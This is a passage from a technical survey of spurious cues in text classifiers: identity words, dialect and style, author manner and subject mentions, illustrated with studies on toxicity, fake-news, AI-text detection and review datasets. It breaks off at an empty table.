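Templates contain only the terms that someone thought to list. Borkan and colleagues therefore also released the roughly 1.8 million comments that became CivilComments. Crowd workers recorded which identities were mentioned in 450,000 of them. Their labels cover phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a list of identity words would miss. Overall, 8% of the comments were toxic, compared with 14% of those that mentioned women, 15% of those that mentioned men and 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality.

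Researchers who study shortcuts mostly use a smaller version of the dataset. In its training data, 17,784 of the 108,121 comments that mention an identity are toxic (16.4%), compared with 12,731 of the other 161,217 (7.9%). Zhou and Zhu report that BERT with ordinary training reaches an average accuracy of 92.6% but a worst-group accuracy of only 57.4%.

Cue-only accuracy doesn't show that mentioning an identity is a cue. Most comments are non-toxic whether or not they mention an identity, so the best rule that uses only this cue labels every comment "non-toxic". Its accuracy is 88.7%, the same as without the cue.

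The large gap between average and worst-group accuracy is also hard to interpret. A classifier that labelled every comment "non-toxic" would have a worst-group accuracy of zero without using identity words. Some of the gap may therefore come from the scarcity of toxic comments rather than from the cue. To separate the two, an evaluator can compare accuracy on non-toxic comments that mention an identity with accuracy on those that don't, and do the same for toxic comments.

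Better pretraining doesn't seem to solve the problem. Ravuru and Srivastava found a worst-group accuracy of 59.0% for BERT and 55.7% for RoBERTa, although RoBERTa was much less susceptible to word overlap in sentence pairs.

### Why deleting the words is not enough

Deleting "Spielberg" from every review removes it as a cue, but deleting a list of identity words is less effective because a model can learn what the words have in common.

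A simple calculation shows how. Suppose a model represents each identity word with two features of equal size: one that all identity words share and one that belongs to that word alone. In training, *k* identity words go with the toxic label, and the model fits the data if each word adds 1 to the toxicity score. It can do this with a weight *s* on the shared feature and a weight *o* on each word's own feature, as long as *s* + *o* = 1. If training favours small weights, it minimises *s*² + *k**o*², which gives

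*s* = *k*/(*k* + 1) and *o* = 1/(*k* + 1)

An identity word that never appeared in training still has the shared feature, so it adds *k*/(*k* + 1) to the score. That is half the full effect with one training word (*k* = 1) and 90% with nine. If you delete seven of the nine words from the training data, the other two still produce a shared weight of 2/3, so any deleted word would add two thirds of the full effect in a new comment.

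Chew and colleagues' results suggest that real models do something similar. The nearest neighbours of "gay" included "beard", "dog" and "wood" before training on comments labelled for toxicity. After training, they included "lesbians", "black" and "foreigner", as well as swear words. Training had brought together words for groups that people insult but that otherwise have little in common.

The calculation also suggests that a cue will not spread when one member of a set goes with the positive label and another equally often with the negative label. The best shared weight is then zero, and the model has to learn each word separately. This may be why "film" was almost unaffected when Chew and colleagues tied "movie" to negative reviews and "book" to positive ones. They measured how much the sentiment of a word's 100 nearest neighbours changed during training. The change was 67.4 points for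 "movie" but 0.03 for its near-synonym "film".

Deletion also leaves phrases such as "same-sex marriage" in place, and it can remove genuine evidence of toxicity. "I hate all Muslims" is toxic and "I hate all Mondays" is not, so deleting the noun removes the only difference between them.

Adding harmless examples avoids some of these difficulties, but it can also miss members of the category. The later version of Perspective's classifier improved on short comments for most groups, but not on those that mentioned black or Asian people, groups for which the developers had added no examples.

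### Word cues in prompts

A model can also pick up a word cue without any training. In *in-context learning*, the user puts a few labelled examples in the prompt and asks the model to label a new text. Tang and colleagues tested this in 2023 with two older language model families, GPT-2 and OPT. They used four examples and ended those with one label with either the word "movie" or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added the same word or sentence to test texts with a different label.

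The largest model, OPT-13B, was 96% accurate on film-review sentences with ordinary prompts. The added word lowered its accuracy by 21 points and the added sentence by 34. In control tests, adding the cue only to the prompt or only to the test texts usually changed accuracy by less than five points, which suggests that the link between cue and label caused the larger drops. In a test with eight examples, a cue in only one of them did more harm than a cue in four.

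Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models rely more on such cues. Averaging their results over three sentiment datasets gives less support for this.

| Model | Average drop, added word | Average drop, added sentence |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 9.9 points | 29.7 points |
| OPT-2.7B | 6.1 | 34.4 |
| OPT-6.7B | 8.8 | 31.0 |
| OPT-13B | 20.2 | 33.2 |

With the added word, only the largest model differs clearly from the others, and with the added sentence there is no clear trend. The smaller GPT-2 model's results are uninformative here because it barely beat guessing even without a cue. All of these models are far weaker than current ones, so the size of the drops is poor evidence of how a model released in 2026 would behave.

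Set phrases remain a concern in newer kinds of data. Ravuru and Srivastava searched RewardBench2, a collection of chatbot answers that people have marked as better or worse, for patterns that predict the verdict. In its safety section, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161. This may not be a cue, since refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request. They did not test whether any model relies on the apology itself, which could be done by comparing refusals that apologise with equally firm refusals that don't.

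## Style cues: register, author and dialect

Style affects the whole text, unlike a planted name. A formal review differs from a casual one in its words, grammar, punctuation and sentence length. Changing only one of these leaves the others in place, so removing a style cue requires paraphrasing the whole text.

Classifiers can pick up style easily because many weak signals add up. Suppose each word of a formal review is, on average, 1.05 times as likely in formal prose as in casual prose. If the words occurred independently, a 100-word review would be about 130 times as likely in formal prose (1.05¹⁰⁰). A search that examined one word at a time might still find no strong cue.

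### Dialect and toxicity

The best-documented style cue in real data is African American English. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that markers of the dialect were associated with toxicity labels in several widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets learned the association. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of such research, tweets in the dialect were up to twice as likely to be labelled offensive. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of tweets.

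Sap and co-authors' experiment with prompts about dialect showed that part of the problem lies with the annotators. The review also describes a 2022 study in which Sap and co-authors measured annotators' beliefs. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels could therefore flag harmless posts by Black users and miss abuse directed at them.

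Davidson and colleagues compared different tweets in the two dialects, so the tweets could also have differed in subject or hostility. Pairs of texts with the same content give stronger evidence that dialect itself matters. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used such pairs in *Rejected Dialects* to test reward models, which score possible chatbot answers during training so that the chatbot learns to produce the better ones. The reward models were about 4% less accurate on average at matching human preferences when the texts were in African American English. They often gave a higher score to the mainstream English version of a text, and they favoured replies in mainstream English even when the prompt was in African American English.

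Toxicity classifiers can still be biased against African American English, years after researchers first described the problem. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used classifier. Its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. The practical harm depends on the threshold at which a platform removes posts. If the average identity hate scores were 0.01 and 0.088, for example, a threshold of 0.5 might affect few posts in either dialect. Ghimire built an interactive tool to show how the choice of threshold turns biased scores into unequal treatment.

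### Who supplied the content of a peer review?

The Association for Computational Linguistics lets peer reviewers for its conferences use a language model to polish their wording but not to write the substance of a review. A detector used to enforce this rule has to identify whether the reviewer or a model supplied the content. Machine-like wording is only a cue for this, since permitted polishing can also produce it, but it would be genuine evidence if the rule banned all use of language models.

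*CoCoNUTS* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) uses a dataset of 315,535 reviews to separate wording from content. A third of the reviews have human content. Of these, a third are unchanged, a third were translated into Chinese and back by a language model, and a third were polished by a language model. Another third of the dataset has AI content, some of it paraphrased by a second model to make it look more human. In the remaining third, a language model cut parts of a human review and added its own criticisms. The table gives the share of each kind of review that several detectors classified as AI-generated.

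| Detector | Human content | Mixed content | AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastDetectGPT | 53% | 93% | 93% |
| Binoculars (standard threshold) | 16% | 67% | 74% |
| LLM-DetectAIve | 4% | 34% | 84% |

A detector that recognised machine wording perfectly and used nothing else would flag two thirds of the reviews with human content and all of those with AI content. Its average accuracy on the two classes would be (33% + 100%)/2, or about 67%. FastDetectGPT's average accuracy is 70%. The similarity doesn't prove that FastDetectGPT relies on wording alone, but its score is little evidence that it can recognise content.

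Language models can still rely on style when told to ignore it. Chen and colleagues asked four models to classify reviews as human, AI or mixed based on their substance. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with an average F1 of 59 out of 100 after seeing one example of each class. When it reasoned before answering, its score fell to 46. Its reasoning was hidden, but the researchers found that two other models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, often relied on features such as overly polished transitions in their reasoning.

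Chen and colleagues then trained their own detector, CoCoDet, which reached an F1 of 98. To make it represent content and wording separately, they also trained it to identify which model had supplied the content and which family of models had supplied the wording. However, removing either extra task lowered its score by only about half a point, so most of its advantage probably came from training on reviews made in the same way as the test reviews.

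CoCoDet might also have learned to treat mentions of recent research topics as a sign of AI content, because all the untouched human reviews date from 2022 or earlier, while the researchers added papers from a 2024 conference as material for generated reviews. Testing the detector on human and AI reviews of the same papers would rule this out.

### Preferences for an author's manner

An AI system with a recognisable writing style can be the source of what the framework calls an author cue. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this using EmoPrefer, a benchmark in which human annotators watch a video and choose the better of two descriptions of the emotions in it, each written by a different AI system. A model, or "judge", has to predict the annotator's choice.

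The researchers compared trained judges with a simple classifier whose only inputs were the lengths of the two descriptions and the identities of the systems that wrote them. The scores below are weighted F1 out of 100 on 1,625 pairs.

| What the predictor receives | Score |
|---|---|
| Lengths only | 56.1 |
| Names of the two systems only | 65.5 |
| Lengths and names | 65.8 |
| Both descriptions (trained text judge) | 66.5 |
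| Both descriptions, video frames and sound (trained audio-visual judge) | 66.8 |

The trained judges did not receive the systems' names, but they could have inferred them from the writing. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs identified which of the seven systems had written a description 99.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. A system's identity helps predict the annotators' choice because win rates ranged from 32% to 79%. Always choosing the system with the better record matches the annotators' choice in 66% of pairs.

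In the other 552 pairs, the annotators preferred the description from the system with the worse record. The text judge still chose the system with the better record 80% of the time, and the audio-visual judge in the table did so 73% of the time. If the judges had judged mainly on accuracy, they should have chosen the system with the worse record much more often.

Length does not explain the result. In 310 pairs of similar length, the simple classifier scored 64.4 and the two trained judges 65.6 and 65.3. But a system's record may partly reflect quality, because a system that usually describes emotions well should usually win. Yang and colleagues also trained a text judge whose score could not depend on length or the systems' records, and it did little better than chance. They acknowledge that this procedure may have removed real differences in quality along with the style. Their audit shows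 that a judge can score well without checking the video, but it does not establish how much the annotators cared about style.

### Style and truth in news

Fake news often has a more sensational style than real news, but an article's style does not determine whether it is true. Researchers have therefore tested fake-news detectors by changing an article's style while trying to preserve its claims.

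In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) first looked for style cues in existing data. They classified texts as subjective or neutral, then made training and test sets with opposite relationships between subjectivity and the label. The accuracy of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, fell from 88.2% to 41.2% on the Twitter16 dataset. Across all 16 datasets, however, its accuracy fell on eight, stayed the same on five and rose on three. Some of the test sets also seem to be very small. Both Twitter16 figures match fractions of 17 (15/17 and 7/17), which suggests that its test set had a few dozen texts at most.

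Planted styles had a much more consistent effect. When Wan and colleagues used a language model to link a formal or informal tone to the label and reversed the link in the test set, DeBERTa's average accuracy fell from 80.2% to 6.7%. Accuracy hardly changed for two language models that classified the texts from a prompt, without training on them, but it was only 54% and 59% to begin with, so it had little room to fall.

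Prompted models can rely on style cues learned in earlier training. Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on news articles rewritten by a language model. Fake stories were rewritten in the style of CNN or *The New York Times*, and real ones in the style of the *National Enquirer* or *The Sun*, which in effect made the articles an anti-test set for style. With the most damaging combination of outlets, every model's accuracy fell below 50% on all three datasets. On one of them, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 87% to 37%. The models' confidence on that dataset stayed near 95%, so a system that sent only uncertain cases to a human checker would have missed most of these errors.

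In a separate test, sensational and emotional rewriting caused nearly all the loss in performance, while neutral rewriting had little effect. One possible reason is that the sensational and emotional versions all resembled fake news, whatever their original label. But Singh and colleagues caution that the rewrites came from a single model, GPT-3.5, and that unusual text might make *any* task harder. They suggest testing whether the models can still identify the topics of the same rewritten articles. If they can, a general difficulty with unusual text would be a less likely explanation.

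The rewriting instructions may also matter. For these anti-test sets, they asked only for the style of a named outlet, so a tabloid version could exaggerate a true story. *MANTIS* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, in which the rewriting model had to keep every central claim and add no facts, insinuations or certainty. Two annotators checked 60 rewrites and agreed that 58 preserved the claims. The table gives accuracy before and after the style change, which again made fake stories look respectable and real ones like tabloid news.

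| Model | PolitiFact, original | PolitiFact, restyled | GossipCop, original | GossipCop, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the task | 87.0% | 81.8% | 74.8% | 72.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 72.2% | 55.6% | 55.9% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, prompted | 81.1% | 65.6% | 60.2% | 58.3% |

These drops are smaller than those Singh and colleagues found. On PolitiFact, their Llama-3-8B fell from 74% to an average of about 45% across the four combinations of outlets. The models and rewriters differ, so the comparison is rough, but the larger drop may come partly from changes in content. Even with the stricter procedure, the prompted models lost about 16 percentage points on PolitiFact. A model that cannot check an unfamiliar claim has little evidence to use, so its answer can depend more on style.

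Style does not explain every error of this kind. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 labelled 20.9% of real entertainment stories fake, compared with 12.1% of real hard news, such as politics and crime. Rewriting a sample of 50 entertainment stories in a hard-news style corrected two errors but introduced seven, raising the error rate from 22% to 32%. With so few changes, the increase could be chance, but errors should have fallen if the gossipy style were responsible. Some of the model's explanations treated claims about private life as impossible to verify, which suggests that the stories' subject contributed to the errors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such errors and had no comparable gap.

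### Film reviews in Gen Z and Shakespearean English

Studies of real data can't easily vary how closely a style follows the label. In the ICML workshop paper *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) varied this using SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. They used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to rewrite each sentence in either "Gen Z" slang or Shakespearean English while preserving its sentiment. For example, a sentence about an edgy thriller became "Ngl this movie's lowkey intense and hits different" in slang and "a tale most daring" in Shakespearean English.

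In the training data, the researchers paired Gen Z style with positive reviews and Shakespearean style with negative ones, at ratios from 50/50, where style carries no information about the label, to 90/10. In the test data, they assigned styles at random and measured accuracy separately for the four combinations of sentiment and style.

They compared BERT with a version of GPT-2 that classifies a text by estimating how probable it is under each label. At 90/10, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and close to zero for GPT-2. BERT did better however strong the tie between cue and label was, and the gap widened as the tie grew stronger. The pattern was the same for models of several sizes.

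Kasa and colleagues also report overall accuracy of about 90% for both models at 90/10. That can't be the accuracy on the test set with random styles if its four groups are about equal in size. A model with 0% accuracy on one group could reach at most 75% overall, and one with 27% accuracy on a group could reach at most 82%. Accuracy of 90% would be possible on in-distribution data, where the two groups with mismatched styles make up only a tenth of the texts.

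Kasa and colleagues argue that difficulty with Shakespearean English would lower a model's accuracy equally on positive and negative reviews, whereas reliance on a style cue lowers it only on reviews whose style conflicts with their sentiment. The argument is not quite complete, because a model that can't work out the sentiment of a Shakespearean sentence may fall back on the style and answer "negative", which is right for negative reviews and wrong for positive ones. The result would look the same as if the model had identified the sentiment but given the style too much weight. Low worst-group accuracy therefore shows that the model relied on style, but it doesn't show why the genuine evidence was too weak to prevent this.

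### Do generative classifiers avoid shortcuts?

BERT is a *discriminative* classifier, which means that it goes directly from the text to a probability for each label. The version of GPT-2 above is a *generative* classifier. In training, a marker for the correct label comes before each text, and the model learns to predict every token (a word or piece of a word) from the label and the tokens before it. To classify a new text x, it tries each label y in turn and adds up the log-probabilities:

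log p(x | y) = Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, y)

When the labels are equally common, the classifier chooses the one with the highest total. This method requires a model to account for every feature of the text. Li and colleagues favour it because it forces the model to learn more than the cue. Kasa and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, because the model must then also account for the text's style.

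A pervasive style can affect every term in the sum. Suppose a negative review has 20 words in Gen Z style, and the style makes each word 1.2 times as probable after the positive label as after the negative one. The style then favours "positive" by 1.2²⁰, or about 38 to 1. If two words of complaint each favour "negative" by 5 to 1, together they favour it by only 25 to 1, so the style outweighs them.

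A perfect generative model wouldn't make this mistake. After a few slang words it would predict more slang under either label, so further slang would add almost no evidence. In data with a 90/10 tie, the whole style would favour "positive" by only 9 to 1, however long the review was, and the complaint would outweigh it. By Bayes' theorem, a perfect discriminative model would reach the same answer. The mistake can arise if a generative model keeps using the label, rather than the earlier words, to predict the style. Kasa and colleagues did not measure each word's contribution, so this explanation of GPT-2's failure is possible but untested.

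#### The controlled experiments

BERT and GPT-2 differ in more than how they classify text. Unlike GPT-2, BERT can use the words after a position as well as those before it. The two models also learned from different data, and GPT-2 is larger, with about 137 million parameters against BERT's 110 million. For a fairer comparison, Kasa and colleagues trained two small networks of nearly equal size on lists of random numbers. One number in each list was genuine evidence, another was a cue that matched the label 90% of the time, and the rest were noise.

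The discriminative network had higher overall and worst-group accuracy with small, medium and large amounts of data. A second comparison, between two transformers (the type of network behind BERT and GPT-2), gave a similar result. But as the researchers added noise, the accuracy of the generative network in the first comparison fell almost to chance. On in-distribution data, a model that simply followed the cue would be right 90% of the time, so such a low score suggests that the network had trouble learning anything useful, rather than that it relied on a shortcut.

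Li and colleagues had used similar data to compare logistic regression, a simple discriminative method, with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a generative method that describes the data for each label with a normal distribution. They found an advantage for LDA, which made almost no use of the cue when the genuine evidence was very consistent, with a standard deviation σ of 0.15 around +1 or −1. But when they raised σ to 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression both in-distribution and out-of-distribution.

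To see how this reversal can happen, suppose the cue is always +1 or −1. For positive examples its mean is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and its variance is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. LDA fits a bell curve to the cue, which describes two separate values badly, and so gives it log-odds of 2 × 0.8/0.36, or about 4.4. This is about double the correct figure of ln 9, or about 2.2. LDA gives the genuine evidence log-odds of 2x/σ², where x is the observed value.

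| | σ = 0.15 | σ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds from typical genuine evidence (x = 1) | 89 | 5.6 |
| Log-odds that LDA gives the cue | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| LDA's accuracy when the cue misleads | Almost 100% | 63% |
| Best possible predictor's accuracy when the cue misleads | Almost 100% | 84% |

These figures assume plenty of data. Genuine evidence outweighs even a cue that LDA counts twice if that evidence is very consistent, but the double counting does considerable harm when the evidence varies more. The first generative network that Kasa and colleagues tested also used bell curves, so it may have miscounted the cue in a similar way. This suggests that the choice between generative and discriminative methods matters less than whether the model describes the data accurately.

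#### Conflicting results on real comments

Both teams also tested on CivilComments, where the cue is a mention of an identity. Kasa and colleagues included another version of GPT-2, which they call *pseudo-generative*. It also learns to predict the text, but the label comes last, so the model can read the whole text before predicting the label in one step. The table gives the worst-group accuracies.

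| Model | 3 million parameters | 30 million | 120 million | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 38.1% | 43.3% | 42.2% | 44.8% |
| GPT-2, label first (generative) | 0.0% | 27.1% | 36.7% | 32.8% |
| GPT-2, label last (pseudo-generative) | 3.8% | 52.9% | 54.0% | 40.6% |

The zero is weak evidence of a shortcut. That model's average accuracy was 88.6%, about what a classifier would get by labelling every comment non-toxic, and another small model of a different design had exactly the same scores. Both had probably failed to learn the task. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), an earlier comparison by some of the same researchers, supports this reading. It found that among single-layer models, only the discriminative one kept improving as the training data grew.

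At the larger sizes, the two studies' results differ even on which label position is better. Li and colleagues trained the same architecture in three ways. Worst-group accuracy was 61.4% with the label first, 35.4% with the label last, and 35.7% when the model learned to predict only the label. In the other study, putting the label last was clearly better. Something besides the form of the classifier must therefore affect the results.

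Part of the explanation may be the balance between missing toxic comments and labelling harmless ones toxic. Li and colleagues' label-first model had an average accuracy of 79.8%, compared with about 90% for the two medium-sized and large label-first models in the table. On a dataset where most comments are harmless, a classifier that labels comments toxic more readily will catch more toxic comments but make more mistakes overall. That can raise worst-group accuracy without reducing reliance on the cue. Evaluators could check this by adjusting each model's threshold until all the models label the same share of comments toxic.

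Another weakness of the text experiments is that Kasa and colleagues report using only one random seed. Results can vary between seeds, especially for a measure that depends on the worst of several groups. Nobody has yet trained one architecture on the stylised reviews with the label first and with the label last, using several seeds for each, which would combine the best features of the two studies.

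## Concept cues: subjects discussed and attitudes towards them

A subject that is irrelevant to the label can mislead a classifier through being mentioned (concept occurrence) or through the writer's attitude towards it (concept correlation). Suppose the task is to predict how guests rated a hotel's cleanliness. If guests with dirty rooms also tend to mention the parking, a classifier may learn to predict "dirty" whenever a review mentions parking. If guests who liked the location also tend to like their rooms, it may learn to predict "clean" when a review praises the location.

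To test whether a classifier relies on mentions of parking, evaluators need reviews that mention parking but describe a clean room. To test whether it relies on opinions of the location, they need reviews with mixed opinions, such as praise for the beach and a complaint about dust. Mixed reviews can be scarce because the ratings for different aspects of a product usually agree.

### Why the smell of a beer predicts its palate rating

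*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) measured how the ratings within a review correlate, using about 1.58 million beer reviews from BeerAdvocate. The average correlation between two ratings was 0.635, and the highest, between taste and the overall score, was 0.791. If each rating were simply good or bad, and both were equally common, two ratings with correlation *r* would agree in (1 + *r*)/2 of reviews, which is about 82% for 0.635. A model that used only remarks about smell could therefore predict the palate rating with about 82% accuracy.

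*Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the label is a review's rating for smell. The passage about smell is the genuine evidence for that rating. The reviewer's overall verdict also predicts it, because a good smell contributes to a good verdict. The passage about palate has no direct connection to the rating but tends to agree with it, because palate and smell are related. In the paper's constructed case, each passage alone predicts the label with 90% accuracy, so training that rewards only accuracy does not favor the passage about smell.

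Shared vocabulary makes passages about different aspects of a beer harder to separate. *Comparing Without Saying* (2026) found that reviewers use words such as "balanced" and "refreshing" for taste as well as for aroma or palate. A classifier can learn that such words are positive without learning which aspect they describe. In one example from *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025), a BERT classifier trained only on appearance ratings also detected the reviewer's dislike of the beer's aroma and palate.

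### Which passage does the model use?

Lei and colleagues designed a model that makes this visible. One part selects a few words from the review, called a *rationale*, and the other predicts the rating from those words alone. In about 1,000 reviews, annotators had marked which aspect each sentence discusses, so researchers can check whether the selected words come from the right passage.

Chang and colleagues trained such models on 10,000 reviews whose ratings were closely correlated and measured their accuracy on reviews whose ratings were less closely correlated. They compared the standard method with their own, which penalises a selection of words if its relationship to the label differs between two groups of training reviews. Each model selected 20 words per review.

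| Aspect | Accuracy, standard method | Accuracy, Chang and colleagues' method | Selected words on the right aspect, standard | Selected words on the right aspect, Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 78% | 81% | 14% | 58% |
| Aroma | 79% | 82% | 34% | 43% |
| Palate | 77% | 80% | 20% | 44% |

The accuracies differ by only three or four points, although the models often used different passages. For appearance, the standard method did no better than random selection. The reported figures imply that an average review has about 24 words on appearance, and reviews in the full collection average 145 words, so random selection would be right about 17% of the time.

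The second method also sometimes selects the wrong passage. In an example review from *Textual Explanations and Critiques in Recommendation Systems* (2022), it selected the wrong text for palate and taste, while the standard method selected the same text for both aroma and palate.

In *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, Plyler, Green and Chi (2022) tested whether the correlation causes the problem by training the same kind of model on two equally large sets of beer reviews, one with strongly correlated ratings and one with weaker correlations.

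| Aspect | Strong correlation: accuracy | Strong correlation: words on the right aspect | Weaker correlation: accuracy | Weaker correlation: words on the right aspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 76.4% | 56.3% | 81.3% | 86.9% |
| Smell | 79.5% | 45.4% | 78.0% | 79.7% |
| Palate | 82.7% | 35.0% | 68.6% | 46.4% |

When the ratings were strongly correlated, the palate model was the most accurate of the three but the worst at finding the right text. The palate figures for weaker correlations are unreliable, because the share of correct words had a standard deviation of 29 points across six runs.

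Plyler and colleagues also broke the correlation by having a language model rewrite the selected words to express the opposite opinion, reversing the label, and leaving the rest of the review unchanged. For example, "This beer smells great. It tastes terrific" becomes "This beer smells awful. It tastes terrific", with a negative label for smell. For smell, adding these reviews to the strongly correlated data raised the share of words on the right aspect from 45.4% to 61.8%. Adding rewritten reviews that kept the original opinion lowered it slightly, to 41.7%, so the improvement did not come from having more data.

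The method depends on the first model's selections. If that model mistakenly selects the taste passage, the rewrite reverses the taste opinion and attaches the new label to unchanged remarks about smell, which weakens the genuine evidence. Plyler and colleagues calculate that the method helps only if the first model is wrong less than half the time when both passages are equally informative.

#### Most beer experiments use cleaned data

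Lei and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing reviews whose aspect ratings were less correlated. They predicted each aspect's rating from the other four with a simple linear model and kept the reviews with the largest errors, 80,000 to 90,000 per aspect. They left out taste because its correlation with the overall score remained above 0.5. On the selected reviews, their model took 96% of its words from the right passage for appearance, 95% for smell and 80% for palate.

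Many later studies use this selection. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2018) drew on it for datasets on look, aroma and palate, each with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. The framework's benchmark starts from those datasets and adds its own concept cues. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) also chose the cleaned version because the raw reviews contain many spurious correlations. High scores on "beer reviews" may therefore be a poor guide to how a model would handle reviews as people write them.

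### When a mention is enough

Yuhang Zhou and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of concept occurrence. They examined three subjects in each of four review datasets: Amazon shoe reviews, IMDB film reviews, Yelp reviews and CeBaB restaurant reviews. They also examined two subjects in the yes/no questions of BoolQ.

Only CeBaB came with human labels for the subjects. For the other datasets, the researchers asked ChatGPT which subjects the texts discussed and chose common ones whose presence should not affect the answer. ChatGPT then marked each text twice, and they kept only the texts it marked the same way both times. As a check, they had it mark "service" in CeBaB, where it matched the human labels 90.4% of the time, compared with an average agreement of 92.9% among five human annotators.

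#### Measuring the bias

If a model ignores a subject, it should be equally accurate on texts with and without it, provided the texts have the same label. For each label *i*, Yuhang Zhou and colleagues therefore calculate

Δᵢ = accuracy on texts with label *i* that mention the subject − accuracy on texts with label *i* that don't

With two labels, 1 for positive and 0 for negative, their measure of bias is

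Bias@C = Δ₁ − Δ₀

With more than two labels, they average this difference over all pairs of labels, always subtracting the lower label's value from the higher one's. A positive result means that mentioning the subject pushes the model towards higher ratings. The figures below are an invented example.

| | Mentions music | Doesn't mention music | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive reviews** | 95% correct | 92% correct | +3 |
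| **Negative reviews** | 83% correct | 92% correct | −9 |

Bias@C is 3 − (−9) = 12 points. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, accuracy is 89% on reviews that mention music and 92% on the others, so the averages differ by only three points. The subtraction also removes differences in general difficulty. If accuracy were five points lower on reviews that mention music, whatever their label, both values of Δ would be −5 and Bias@C would be zero.

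However, Bias@C can be high without a shortcut if the subject makes only one label harder to recognise. For example, a critic who dislikes a film may still praise its soundtrack, and a model could misclassify the review because of the praise rather than the mention of music.

#### Results with original and skewed data

The researchers trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the original datasets. "Music" in IMDB had a Bias@C of 12.07, and "style" in the shoe reviews had 11.56. The other ten review subjects scored between −0.9 and 3.7. For comparison, they then trained it on skewed data in which every text that mentioned the subject had the more common type of label. For example, they removed all the less favourable shoe reviews that mentioned colour.

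| Subject | Texts kept if they mention it | Bias@C, original | Bias@C, skewed | Accuracy on texts that mention it, original | Accuracy on texts that mention it, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (shoes) | Positive | 1.38 | 14.99 | 55.5% | 48.2% |
| Food (CeBaB) | Positive | −0.71 | 14.94 | 74.1% | 58.1% |
| Service (Yelp) | Negative | 2.44 | −3.85 | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Music (IMDB) | Positive | 12.07 | 8.25 | 88.9% | 89.3% |
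| History (BoolQ) | "Yes" | 5.21 | 50.63 | 57.9% | 55.2% |

For 13 of the 14 subjects, the bias moved in the direction of the skew. Average accuracy fell from 79.4% to 74.3% on reviews that mentioned the subject, and from 78.1% to 76.6% on reviews that did not.

The very large effect for history fits the log-odds calculation, in which a cue matters most when the genuine evidence is weak. BoolQ had only 2,393 training texts, and DistilBERT did little better than guessing even with the original data. Llama 2, a larger model that was about 80% accurate on the same questions, had a bias of 0.82 with the original data and 2.73 with the skewed data.

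Llama 2 was also less affected on reviews. Across the 12 review subjects, skewing the data moved the bias in the expected direction by an average of 6.3 points for DistilBERT and 1.8 for Llama 2. The two models differed in training as well as size. The researchers adjusted all of DistilBERT's weights but only a small number of weights added to Llama 2.

"Music" was the exception for DistilBERT, as its bias fell after skewing. Yuhang Zhou and colleagues don't explain why, but one possibility is that much of the original bias did not come from the number of positive and negative reviews. Llama 2's bias for "comedy" also fell, from 1.23 to 0.40, and its bias for "country" in BoolQ hardly changed.

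#### Eight examples in a prompt

The prompting experiments give some support to this explanation. Each prompt gave GPT-3.5 eight labelled examples, four of which mentioned the subject. In the balanced prompts, the subject did not predict the label. In the skewed prompts, the four that mentioned the subject had one label and the other four had the opposite label.

Skewing the prompt moved the bias in the expected direction for nine of the 12 review subjects. The exceptions were music, food in Yelp and ambiance in CeBaB. The average change over all 12 was 1.2 points in the expected direction. The changes are small, and each figure averages only three choices of examples, so some could be due to chance.

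Even with balanced prompts, GPT-3.5 had a bias of 6.40 for music and 11.58 for style. It may have learned these associations in earlier training, or reviews that mention these subjects may be harder to classify when they are negative. Mentions of style may also be genuine evidence that a review is positive. "Stylish" and "comfort" are among the ten words most closely tied to the subject, and a shoe review that uses them is often praising the shoe.

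#### Do similar words explain the bias?

Yuhang Zhou and colleagues suggest that models learn concept cues because they represent words for the same subject similarly, so a cue learned from one word extends to others, as can happen with identity words. To test this, they passed the words most closely tied to size, colour and style through the trained DistilBERT and grouped the representations by similarity. They found four small clusters, each containing words for a single subject.

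This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't show that the clusters cause the bias. The researchers entered the words one at a time, and similar clusters could have existed before the model trained on the reviews. A stronger test would check whether subjects with tighter clusters also have a higher bias.

#### Rebalancing the data

The researchers tried three remedies on the eight review subjects with a bias above 1. They removed texts until the subject no longer predicted the label, added texts written by ChatGPT to achieve the same balance, or masked the ten words most closely tied to the subject. ChatGPT wrote the added texts by inserting a mention of the subject into reviews with the less common label, without changing the sentiment.

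| Training data | Average size of Bias@C | Music | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
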